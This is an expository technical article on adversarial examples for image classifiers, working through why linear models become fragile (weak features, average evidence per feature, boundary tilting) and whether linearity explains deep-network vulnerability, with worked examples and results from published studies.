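An attack that shifts the score much more than noise does may still need to be large, because it has to overcome the margin, which may also grow as features are added. Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, in response to the argument based on the attacker's shift, εmn. They argued that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as n increases, the ordinary score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so its ratio to the attacker's shift stays constant.

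The researchers tested this on two sets of MNIST 3s and 7s, the original 28 by 28 pixel images and copies enlarged to 200 by 200 using linear interpolation. To add some variety, they changed every pixel in both sets by a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05. They then trained a linear support vector machine on each set and moved the test images along the weight vector until 99% of them had the wrong label. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7% before the attack, and their weights looked much the same when displayed as images.

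The attack needed a change with a Euclidean length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. For a fixed change per pixel, this length is proportional to the side of the image, so we divide by the sides, 28 and 200, to compare the two. This gives 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, or about 42 and 40 grey levels. The classifier was almost as robust on the large images as on the small ones, despite having 51 times as many features.

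This is strong evidence that increasing the dimension doesn't always make a linear classifier more fragile. But interpolated pixels add almost no information to the original pixels, so the test doesn't establish what happens when new features do add information.

### Average evidence per feature

The formula for the smallest flipping ε can settle it. Suppose for now that the bias b is zero. Each weight wᵢ equals |wᵢ| sign(wᵢ), so the smallest flipping ε is

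y(w·x) / ||w||₁ = (|w₁|e₁ + … + |wₙ|eₙ) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), where eᵢ = y sign(wᵢ) xᵢ.

This is an average of the numbers eᵢ, weighted by the absolute values of the classifier's weights. We can call eᵢ the evidence from feature i, which is positive if the feature pushes the score towards the true class and negative if it pushes the score away. The sign perturbation lowers every eᵢ by ε, so it also lowers their average by ε, and the input reaches the boundary when the average is zero.

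In Karpathy's ten-feature example, the true class is −1, and the features' evidence for it is 2, −1, −3, −2, −2, 2, −1, 4, 5 and −1. All the weights have the same absolute value, so the smallest ε that flips the classification is the plain average of these numbers, 0.3. The average is 2.3 if we ignore the signs, but most of the evidence cancels out. An input can therefore be easy to attack either because each feature provides little evidence or because the evidence from different features conflicts.

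If the classifier has a nonzero bias, we can choose any reference image r on the decision boundary and replace xᵢ with xᵢ − rᵢ in the definition of the evidence. The average is then still the smallest ε that flips the classification.

The number of features no longer appears in the formula. If we replace each pixel with four copies and divide its weight equally among them, the average stays the same, since each value appears four times with a quarter of the weight. Giving each copy the full original weight also leaves the average unchanged, although it makes both the margin and the attacker's shift four times as large. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits come close to this case.

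The effect of copying pixels depends on how the copies share the original weight. A classifier could give one copy of a pixel twice the original weight and the other copy the negative of it. The score would stay the same on every unattacked image, but an attacker could move the two copies in opposite directions. If the classifier split every pixel's weight this way, its smallest flipping ε would fall to a third of its original value. Training a support vector machine discourages such weights because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when the copies share the weight equally.

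Adding features with weaker evidence lowers the average. Suppose 100 features each have a weight of size 1 and provide evidence of 0.3. The margin is 30 and the smallest flipping ε is 0.3. Now add 900 features with the same weight size that each provide evidence of 0.05. The margin rises to 75, so a logistic regression would become more confident, but the smallest flipping ε falls to 75/1,000 = 0.075. If the new weights had a size of only 0.1, the margin would be 34.5 and the smallest flipping ε would be 34.5/190, or about 0.18. New features with evidence above 0.3 would make the classifier more robust.

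In the line images of Fawzi and colleagues, the evidence from each pixel weakens as the image grows. The bias cancels the line's contribution to the score, which leaves evidence of a = 0.1/√n from each of the n pixels. When the images grow from 25 pixels to 2,500, the smallest max-norm perturbation ε that flips the classification falls from 0.02 to 0.002, while the Euclidean distance to the boundary stays at 0.1.

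Tanay and Griffin devised an artificial problem that shows the opposite extreme. Their images have 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, a linear support vector machine gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. With 5,000 equal weights, the sign perturbation is about 71 times as effective as random noise. But each of those pixels starts 0.5 from mid-grey, on the side of the correct class, so the attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary. A person could then no longer tell which class the image belonged to. Although these images have almost 13 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit, the attack fails at ε = 0.25, which was enough to make the logistic regression misclassify nearly all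 the 3s and 7s.

Research on linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has also found that adding features can make a model either more or less robust. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) derives conditions under which the error under attack grows without limit as features are added, while the ordinary test error goes to zero. The error under attack grows because the norm of the weights increases with the number of features. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) includes an example in which more features make a model more robust. That model uses the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. According to the same paper, the opposite happens when "smallest" refers to the Euclidean norm but the attacker has a max-norm limit.

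High input dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier vulnerable, although Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that "sufficient dimensionality" is enough. Their formula for the shift in the score is right. With many features, a tiny change to each one can add up to a large change in the score if the weights stay the same size on average, and the attacker has a large advantage over random noise if many weights matter. But a small change flips the label only if the average evidence is also small, which happens when a classifier puts much of its total weight on features that are weak or that contradict one another. Ordinary training often produces such weights because weak features can still improve accuracy.

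### What happens as real inputs grow

The evidence can weaken as the number of inputs grows if the weights are random. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that m usually shrinks as n increases. Neural networks normally start training from random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the outputs of their units at a similar scale whatever the number of inputs. The attacker's shift, εmn, then grows as √n instead of n. Going from 784 inputs to 150,528 multiplies the number of inputs by 192 but the shift by only about 14.

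The ordinary score doesn't keep up even with this slower growth. With random weights, about half the pixels raise the score and the rest lower it, so their contributions mostly cancel and the average contribution shrinks as 1/√n. If the pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 and there is no bias, the smallest ε that flips the classification is typically around 0.02 with 784 features. With 150,528 features it is around 0.0016, less than half a grey level. Tanay and Griffin's claim that the score grows in proportion to n therefore also requires the weights to stay equally aligned with the image as n grows.

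A linear classifier with random weights is useless, and training should make its weights agree better with the data. But in experiments on neural networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability still grew with input size after training. The growth weakened and eventually disappeared as they increased the regularization, a penalty on how sharply the loss responds to changes in the input. They attributed the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images, because neighbouring pixels become more alike at higher resolution, which should make classification easier.

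Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, separated the two explanations by replacing each MNIST pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that this doesn't change the best robustness any classifier can achieve, provided the Euclidean size of the attack grows in proportion to the side of the image. Networks with ordinary training still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. Networks trained on attacked images closely followed the theorem's prediction, tolerating changes twice as large each time the side of the image doubled, so the extra fragility of the ordinary networks came from the way they were trained.

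The same experiments included two sets of images with nearly the same number of features but very different content. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 features, and the small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in the standard CIFAR-10 collection have 3,072. Both sets have ten classes. Networks trained on the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without training on attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs.

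A sharper photograph contains real detail that copied pixels do not add. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank the same high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 neural networks on three collections. For each size, they took the most robust network and measured the mean squared change that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. From the smallest size to the largest, this fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and by more than 20 for AI-generated pictures, where the task was to name the generator. Taking square roots gives the typical change per pixel, which fell by factors of about 2.4 and more than 4. The number of features grew 39-fold, so a 1/√n rule would have predicted that the change per pixel would fall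 by a factor of about 6.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a classifier relies on weaker cues, as it probably does when telling image generators apart. That would fit the average-evidence formula, though the formula is exact only for linear classifiers. They do not determine whether the effect comes from the geometry of the images or the design of the networks.

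## Weak features that make a model accurate and fragile

A weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance. A classifier that adds up thousands of weak features can still be right almost every time, and ordinary training pushes it to use them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a small classification problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to calculate how much accuracy such a classifier gains and how easily an attacker can remove that gain.

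### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features has a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number. Given the label, the features are independent.

Let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. In class +1, a weak feature has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is negative almost as often as it is positive. Its sign matches the label with probability Φ(0.03), or about 51%, where Φ(t) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t.

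The average of the 10,000 weak features has the same mean as each feature, 0.03, but a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, because independent errors partly cancel. It has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean, so it gives the right label with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, and averaging about 3,000 weak features is enough to match it.

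A linear classifier can compute this average by giving every weak feature a weight of 1/d and x₁ a weight of zero. The ℓ1 norm of these weights is 1, so the sign perturbation lowers every margin by exactly ε. The margin's mean falls from η to η − ε, its standard deviation stays at 1/√d, and the robust accuracy is Φ((η − ε)√d).

| ε | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of x₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
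| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 15.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

An ε of 0.06 is 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation. Random changes of ±0.06 to every feature would leave the average right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy at every ε below 1, because a change smaller than 1 can't flip the sign of x₁.

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023) give a general test for telling such features apart. A feature is useful if its product with the label is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive under the worst allowed change to the input. The average is 0.9 for x₁ but only 0.03 for a weak feature, so any ε above 0.03 can make the weak feature's average negative.

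### Accuracy under attack for Gaussian classes

The same calculation works for any weights. Suppose feature i has mean yμᵢ and standard deviation σ, all features are normal and independent given the label, and the bias is zero. The margin y(w·x) is then a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ||w||₂. The sign perturbation subtracts ε||w||₁ from every margin. The classifier is right when what remains is positive, which happens with probability

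Φ((w·μ − ε||w||₁) / (σ||w||₂)).

In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) derive a version that also covers correlated features and classes of unequal size. When features are correlated, the standard deviation of the score within a class replaces σ||w||₂.

The formula explains why ordinary training spreads weight so widely. Without an attack, accuracy depends only on w·μ/||w||₂. If the classifier ignores a feature with a tiny positive mean μᵢ, giving that feature a small weight h adds hμᵢ to w·μ but only about h²/(2||w||₂) to ||w||₂. When h is small enough, h² is negligible beside h, so the ratio increases. The most accurate classifier therefore uses every feature with a nonzero mean, and it makes each weight proportional to μᵢ.

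An attack also subtracts εh through the new weight, which is of the same order as the gain, so under attack the feature helps only if μᵢ is larger than ε. Ordinary training does not account for this reduction because its loss is computed only on unattacked inputs.

An example problem has one strong Gaussian feature with mean 2 and 400 weak ones with mean 0.1, all with standard deviation 1. The strong feature alone gives a standard accuracy of Φ(2), or 97.7%. Using all the features, with weights proportional to their means, raises this to 99.8%. At ε = 0.2, the strong feature alone is still 96.4% accurate, while the classifier that uses all the features drops to 44%. The weak features contribute 40 of the 42 units in that classifier's ℓ1 norm but only half of its mean margin.

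Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, worked out the Euclidean case, where the best possible robust accuracy is Φ((||μ||₂ − ε)/σ). A ratio ||μ||₂/σ of 3 gives an error rate of about 0.1% without an attack, however many features there are. An attack of length 3σ then halves the accuracy. The random noise in an input has a typical length of σ√d, so when d = 10,000 this attack is only 3% as long as the noise. For a classifier to withstand attacks whose length is a fixed fraction of the noise length, the ratio has to grow in proportion to √d.

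### A limit on every classifier

One might hope that a cleverer classifier could use the weak features when they are trustworthy and ignore them when an attacker has changed them. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in their problem no classifier can do this well enough, linear or not. Their Theorem 2.1 covers any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, where δ stands for an error rate and not for a change to the input. Against an attacker with ε of at least 2η, its robust accuracy is at most

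pδ / (1 − p).

When p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 19% accuracy on attacked ones, and one with 96% accuracy on ordinary inputs can have at most 76%.

In 100 typical inputs, the weak features always follow the true class's distribution, while x₁ agrees with the true class in 95 and contradicts it in five. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy misclassifies at most one of the 100, so it follows the weak features rather than x₁ in at least four of those five.

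The attacker now subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes the feature's distribution from N(ηy, 1) to N(−ηy, 1), which is the distribution for the other class. In 95 inputs, x₁ is right and the weak features are wrong. These inputs have the same distribution as the original conflicts, so the classifier cannot distinguish them. It follows the weak features at least four times out of five, as before, and gets at least 76 of the 95 wrong. In the other five inputs, x₁ is wrong as well. A classifier whose one original mistake was on a conflict gets all five wrong, which leaves 19 of the 100 inputs right.

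In the general proof, the classifier may distribute its mistakes differently. Let u be its error rate on ordinary inputs where x₁ agrees with the weak features, and v its error rate where they conflict. The standard error is pu + (1 − p)v, which is at most δ. The accuracy under attack is pv + (1 − p)u. Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pv + p²u/(1 − p), which is at least the accuracy under attack because p is at least one half.

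At a standard accuracy of 95%, the theorem limits robust accuracy to 95%. This limit is tight, because a classifier that uses only x₁ achieves both. More training data can't raise the limit, since the theorem holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

### What a support vector machine learns

Theorem 2.1 does not establish whether ordinary training produces the accurate classifier or the robust one. Theorem 2.2 covers a support vector machine trained to minimize the average hinge loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, with the penalty set so that the weights have a Euclidean norm of 1. If p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d, the trained classifier has a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% against an ε of at least 2η. With 10,000 weak features, η must be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the worked example.

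The proof first shows that all weak features get the same weight. If two of them had different weights, swapping the weights would give an equally good solution, because the features have the same distribution. Averaging the two solutions would not increase the hinge loss and would reduce the penalty, so unequal weights can't be optimal.

The weak features therefore act as a single combined feature z, their sum divided by √d. When η = 4/√d, z has mean 4y and variance 1. Tsipras and colleagues show that if z gets less weight than x₁, the classifier has a large loss on the inputs where x₁ is wrong, and its average loss is more than 0.016(1 − p), which is at least 0.0004. Putting all the weight on z gives an average loss below 0.0004. So the optimal classifier gives z at least as much weight as x₁, and z determines the label whenever its absolute value is above 1. With probability Φ(3), z is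 above 1 in absolute value and has the correct sign before the attack, and with the same probability it is above 1 in absolute value and has the wrong sign afterwards.

Φ(3) is 99.87%, so the proof supports a stronger claim about robust accuracy than "below 1%". Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) put it below 0.2% in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*. They also write that the sign of a single weak feature can reach 99% standard accuracy, but they must mean the sign of the average.

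A support vector machine trained on worst-case inputs would instead put all its weight on x₁ and classify inputs correctly with probability p, whether or not they are attacked.

### Why attacks transfer

An attack transfers when a change designed to fool one model also fools another. Tsipras and colleagues use their problem to offer an explanation, which is that any model trained on data from the same distribution will rely on the same weak correlations. Lowering every weak feature in class +1 and raising it in class −1 therefore reduces the accuracy of all such models. The attacker needs to know only the sign of each feature's correlation with the label, not any model's weights.

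With limited data, two models won't learn exactly the same signs. Suppose two people each train a simple classifier on separate samples from the worked example, using only the weak features and setting each weight to the average of yxᵢ over the training inputs. Each weight then equals 0.03 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of training inputs. The table gives the second classifier's approximate accuracy at ε = 0.06 when the attacker uses the signs of that classifier's weights or those of the first classifier's weights.

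| Training inputs per model | Standard accuracy | Attacked with its own signs | Attacked with the other model's signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | below 0.1% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 0.2% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With 100 inputs, noise determines many of the signs, and the two models agree on only slightly more than half of them. With 10,000, almost every sign is correct in both, and an attack on one model works as well on the other. The noise in the first row adds to the ℓ1 norm without adding to the average margin, so it doesn't protect a model from an attacker who knows its weights.

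Cagnetta and colleagues describe a theorem about this kind of noise for a related Gaussian problem. A single training example can be enough for standard accuracy above 99%, but the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier by averaging grows at least as fast as √d.

### Handwritten 5s and 7s

Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST by training two logistic regressions to tell 5s from 7s, one on ordinary images and the other on images attacked with ε = 0.2. For each pixel, they measured the absolute value of the average of yxᵢ. When the two classes are equally common, this is half the difference between the pixel's average brightness in 7s and in 5s. A pixel that averages 0.7 in one class and 0.3 in the other scores 0.2, so an attack with ε = 0.2 is just strong enough to make the two averages equal.

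The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation to the label. Some of these correlations may have been accidents of the training set, because even a pixel unrelated to the label will rarely show a correlation of exactly zero over a finite number of images. The classifier trained on attacked images gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, as expected from the condition μᵢ > ε.

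| Training | Standard accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, training images | Standard accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, test images | ℓ1 norm of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 13.7% | 92.1% | 15.0% | 41.1 |
| On attacked images | 94.1% | 76.1% | 70.1% | 74.7% | 13.7 |

At least one of these figures must be wrong. The second classifier's robust accuracy on test images is higher than its standard accuracy, which is impossible if the attack is the worst possible, since an attacker may always leave an image unchanged. The number 13.69 also appears twice in the original table, once as a percentage and once as a norm. The results on training images are at least consistent with each other, and they indicate that robustness lowers standard accuracy by about four percentage points.

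In a second test, the researchers ranked the pixels by correlation and trained classifiers on only the strongest ones, without any attacked images. As they added weaker pixels beyond a certain point, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. A classifier limited to a few strong pixels was even more robust than the one trained on attacked images. Although this test covers only one pair of digits, it is better evidence for the role of weak features than the table, because the training method stayed the same and only the available pixels changed.

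### How much depends on the invented distribution

The weak features are weak only in the coordinates used to define the attacker's limit. *The Fourth Quadrant*, a 2026 paper on misfitting, observes that rotating the coordinates can turn one clear signal into a little evidence in every feature. A rotation can also combine such evidence into one clear signal. Rotating the worked example to make the combined feature z a single coordinate would give that coordinate mean 3y and variance 1. An attacker who could change each new coordinate by only 0.06 would then barely affect the accuracy. Both versions contain the same information about the label. Theorem 2.1 relies on an attacker who can change thousands of features at once, each by a small amount in a harmful direction.

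The attacker also has to change nearly all of the weak features. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who can't change k of them. If k is at least 9/η², the average of those k features is right more than 99% of the time, and a classifier can have both standard and robust accuracy close to 99%. This requires 900 protected features for η = 0.1, but 10,000 for η = 0.03, which is all of them in the worked example. Protecting features is therefore most useful when each one is fairly informative. The researchers suggest using properties that an attacker can't easily alter, such as the shape of a road sign measured by a laser scanner.

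Deleting the weak features would also remove the trade-off. According to *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026), the trade-off comes entirely from the non-robust features when the loss is linear in the features. Preserving the accuracy requires robust replacements, which are hard to find. The Tsipras problem has none, so a classifier without the weak features cannot exceed 95% accuracy.

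A fragile model doesn't always involve a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With x₁ removed and only the weak features left, equal weights give the best standard accuracy and also the best robust accuracy for any ε below η. At ε = 0.02 the robust accuracy is still only 84%, but no other classifier does better. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that for independent Gaussian features, the two optimal classifiers coincide only when all the informative features have means of the same size and, if each feature has the same variance, that size is at least ε. They consider such symmetry unlikely in practice.

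Even when the two classifiers differ, the loss in standard accuracy may be small. For equally common Gaussian classes, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the loss is at most of order ε², so halving the attack size ε cuts this bound to a quarter. Their bound covers only attacks up to half the size needed to move an average input to the boundary. Theorem 2.1 concerns attacks at least twice the needed size, so the two results don't conflict.

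Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, reach a similarly mild conclusion for flexible classifiers. They prove that the boundary of a robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε or ε from the boundary of the most accurate classifier, depending on how smooth the most accurate boundary is. A small shift in the boundary can still change the labels of many inputs if they lie close to it.

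### Real images and human eyes

Theorem 2.1 applies only when the two classes overlap after the attacker has moved their inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for such overlap in four image datasets by measuring the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. After setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, they found large gaps between differently labeled images.

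| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and withstands any change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in the image tasks they studied, and they attribute it to current training methods.

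However, distances within a finite collection can't establish this on their own, because the Tsipras problem would pass the same test. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from the worked example, even the closest two from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is over 60 times the ε of 0.06, yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust there. With 10,000 features, sampled inputs are far apart whether or not the underlying classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only the available images and don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the whole distribution.

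People provide more direct evidence that both kinds of accuracy are possible. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that human vision is usually accurate and unaffected by small changes, and that people supply the labels that count as correct. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that people score below machine learning models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people naturally ignore. They added that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, a trained model may rely on weak features and lose accuracy without them.

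The second reply is stronger, and Prach and Lampert's own results support it. They constructed problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but a single tiny feature also reveals the label. The tiny feature is easy to learn to use, while the number of examples needed to learn the robust classifier grows exponentially with the number of features. They also projected CIFAR-10 images onto directions that contain very little of the images' variation, and could still train accurate classifiers on the result. These classifiers can't be robust, because a small change can overwhelm such faint signals.

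In practice, training neural networks on attacked images can lower their standard accuracy, but the effect varies. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, training with ε = 8/255 reduced standard accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6% on CIFAR-10, while training with ε = 0.1 left it at about 99.3% on MNIST. When they used only a small number of MNIST training images, training on attacked images improved standard accuracy.

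## Whether linearity explains adversarial examples in general

A linear classifier can be both accurate and fragile, but most image classifiers are deep networks, which pass an image through many layers of nonlinear units. When Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for such networks in 2013, they suspected that the nonlinearity was the cause. They suggested that wrong answers might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among the right ones. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that deep networks fail because they are too linear.

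### From linear models to deep networks

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A linear model with many input features is vulnerable, because small changes add up across the features.
2. Close to any given input, a deep network behaves almost like a linear model.
3. An attack designed for linear models should therefore fool deep networks too.

Part of the argument that neural networks are nearly linear came from how people build them. A rectified linear unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Engineers favour such units because functions made of straight pieces are easier to train. They also tune networks with S-shaped units so that the units stay in the middle of the curve, where it is nearly straight.

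Goodfellow and colleagues tested the conclusion in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as linear and takes a single step.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

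The CIFAR-10 images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The networks were small by later standards, but the results changed the debate because such a crude attack should not work on a highly nonlinear function.

The researchers also traced the ten class scores of one maxout network as they moved one image of a 4 along the attack direction. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, although the test covered only one image and one direction. Averaging didn't remove the vulnerability either, since an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

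They also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored template. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. They called such networks resistant, which is too favorable a description of a model that mislabels more than half of the attacked digits, though its low confidence would at least give a warning.

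### How far the premises hold

The premise about linear models is too strong, because high dimension alone doesn't make a linear classifier fragile. But many networks are exactly linear over a short enough distance. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* shows this for a network with one layer of rectified linear units. Around a given image, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as no unit switches, the score is a linear function of the pixels, and its weights come from multiplying the output weights by the input weights of the units that are on. The sign perturbation is then the worst change, just as for a linear classifier.

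The dispute is about how far an image can move before the linear approximation fails. If units switch before the image has moved by ε, the signs computed at the start may no longer be right. Extra steps don't help an attacker against a two-class linear classifier, so any advantage of many-step attacks on a two-class network is a sign of curvature. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) object in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the success of iterative attacks over single-step ones is hard to explain with the linear theory. The survey of rival theories in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes deep networks as only locally linear.

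The success of a single-step attack doesn't show that linearity causes adversarial examples. The step works whenever the loss keeps rising in the chosen direction, even if it doesn't rise linearly. Nor do piecewise linear units make a network's failure inevitable, since training on adversarial examples made a maxout network far more robust with the same kind of units.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that a network with enough hidden units can approximate almost any function, including one that stays flat around each training image and changes in between. A linear score can't do that, because it changes at the same rate everywhere. Calling networks "too linear" therefore describes the functions that ordinary training tends to find, but doesn't explain why training finds them.

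Goodfellow and colleagues' best evidence for a shared linear cause concerns transfer. They tested a linear softmax classifier and an RBF network on images that had fooled a deep maxout network. When the softmax classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network was 54.3%. But weak features would also produce agreement, since models trained on the same data learn the same weak correlations. The RBF network's 54.3% also far exceeds the roughly 11% expected from random guessing among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues interpret this as a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour, but it could equally arise because some digits look more alike than others.

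### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin doubted that the failures of linear and deep models were the same phenomenon. The linearity argument predicted neither the size nor the look of the changes that fooled each model. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s failed only with changes of about 64 grey levels, while GoogLeNet failed with changes of one. The change that fooled GoogLeNet looked like static, whereas the digit classifier's weights looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had considered this pattern unrecognisable, but Tanay and Griffin thought the attack was simply making 3s more like 7s.

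Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, since most combinations of pixels look like static. A decision boundary has to separate the classes inside this region, but the training images hardly constrain its angle outside. If the boundary tilts until it lies close to the images, a short step out of the region will cross it, though random noise seldom moves an image in that direction.

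*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* reduces this to two dimensions. For example, suppose every image of class +1 is (1, 0) and every image of class −1 is (−1, 0), so that only the first feature varies. With no bias, the weights (1, 0) and the weights (1, 5) both classify every image correctly, with a margin of 1. But the smallest ε that flips the classification is 1 for the first set of weights and 1/6 for the second, because the extra weight raises the ℓ1 norm from 1 to 6 without changing the margin.

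In the article, a single noisy training point is enough to make training choose the leaning boundary. Suppose one image of class −1 lies at (0.5, −0.1), on the wrong side. Its second feature differs from that of every other image by only 0.1, and nothing else sets it apart. A boundary through the origin classifies this image correctly only if the second weight is more than five times the first.

ℓ2 regularization adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this makes the lean expensive. A support vector machine that ignores the noisy image can use the weights (1, 0) and accept a hinge loss of 1.5 on that image. To give every image a margin of at least 1, including the noisy one, it needs the weights (1, 15). The sum of squares rises from 1 to 226, and the smallest flipping ε falls to 1/16. Unless the penalty is tiny, training does better to get one image wrong.

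The article also has a more general derivation. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, and then the hinge and logistic losses fall in a nearly straight line as any margin grows. Training therefore maximizes the average Euclidean distance from the images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative. For two equally common classes this distance is

½ D cos θ,

where D is the distance between the two class averages and θ is the tilting angle, between the weight vector and the line that joins the averages. It is largest when θ is zero. A weak penalty lets the weights grow until only misclassified images contribute much to the loss, and training then accepts whatever angle reduces those errors.

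Tilting a linear classifier's boundary reduces its accuracy only slightly if the data barely vary in the direction it tilts towards. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data that vary a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images.

A tilted boundary lowers the average evidence per feature by putting heavy weight on something that carries almost no evidence. Weak features have the same effect on the smallest flipping ε. The two accounts differ because a weak feature improves accuracy on new images, while a boundary that tilts by overfitting only fits accidents of the training set.

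### What regularization did to the digits

Tanay and Griffin first tried to make a linear classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. They took their artificial images, half noise and half solid black or white, on which a linear classifier is very robust, and replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise. With ℓ2 regularization, the decision boundary of a support vector machine tilted by only 3 degrees. Without regularization, the classifier fitted every noise image and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees, so a barely visible, static-like change was enough to fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 features, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference.

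They trained support vector machines on images of 3s and 7s at seven levels of regularization. The tilting angle was 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest. As the angle grew, the weights changed from a smooth difference of averages into something that looked like random noise. At the three weakest levels, the error on training images approached zero while the error on test images rose, as expected from overfitting.

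However, test error was lowest at an intermediate level, where the boundary was already tilted. Some tilting therefore helps on new images, which supports the weak-feature account. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* repeats the experiment on every pair of digits and finds that whether the boundary tilts strongly depends on how hard the pair is to separate. It contrasts 7s and 9s, which are easy to confuse, with 0s and 1s.

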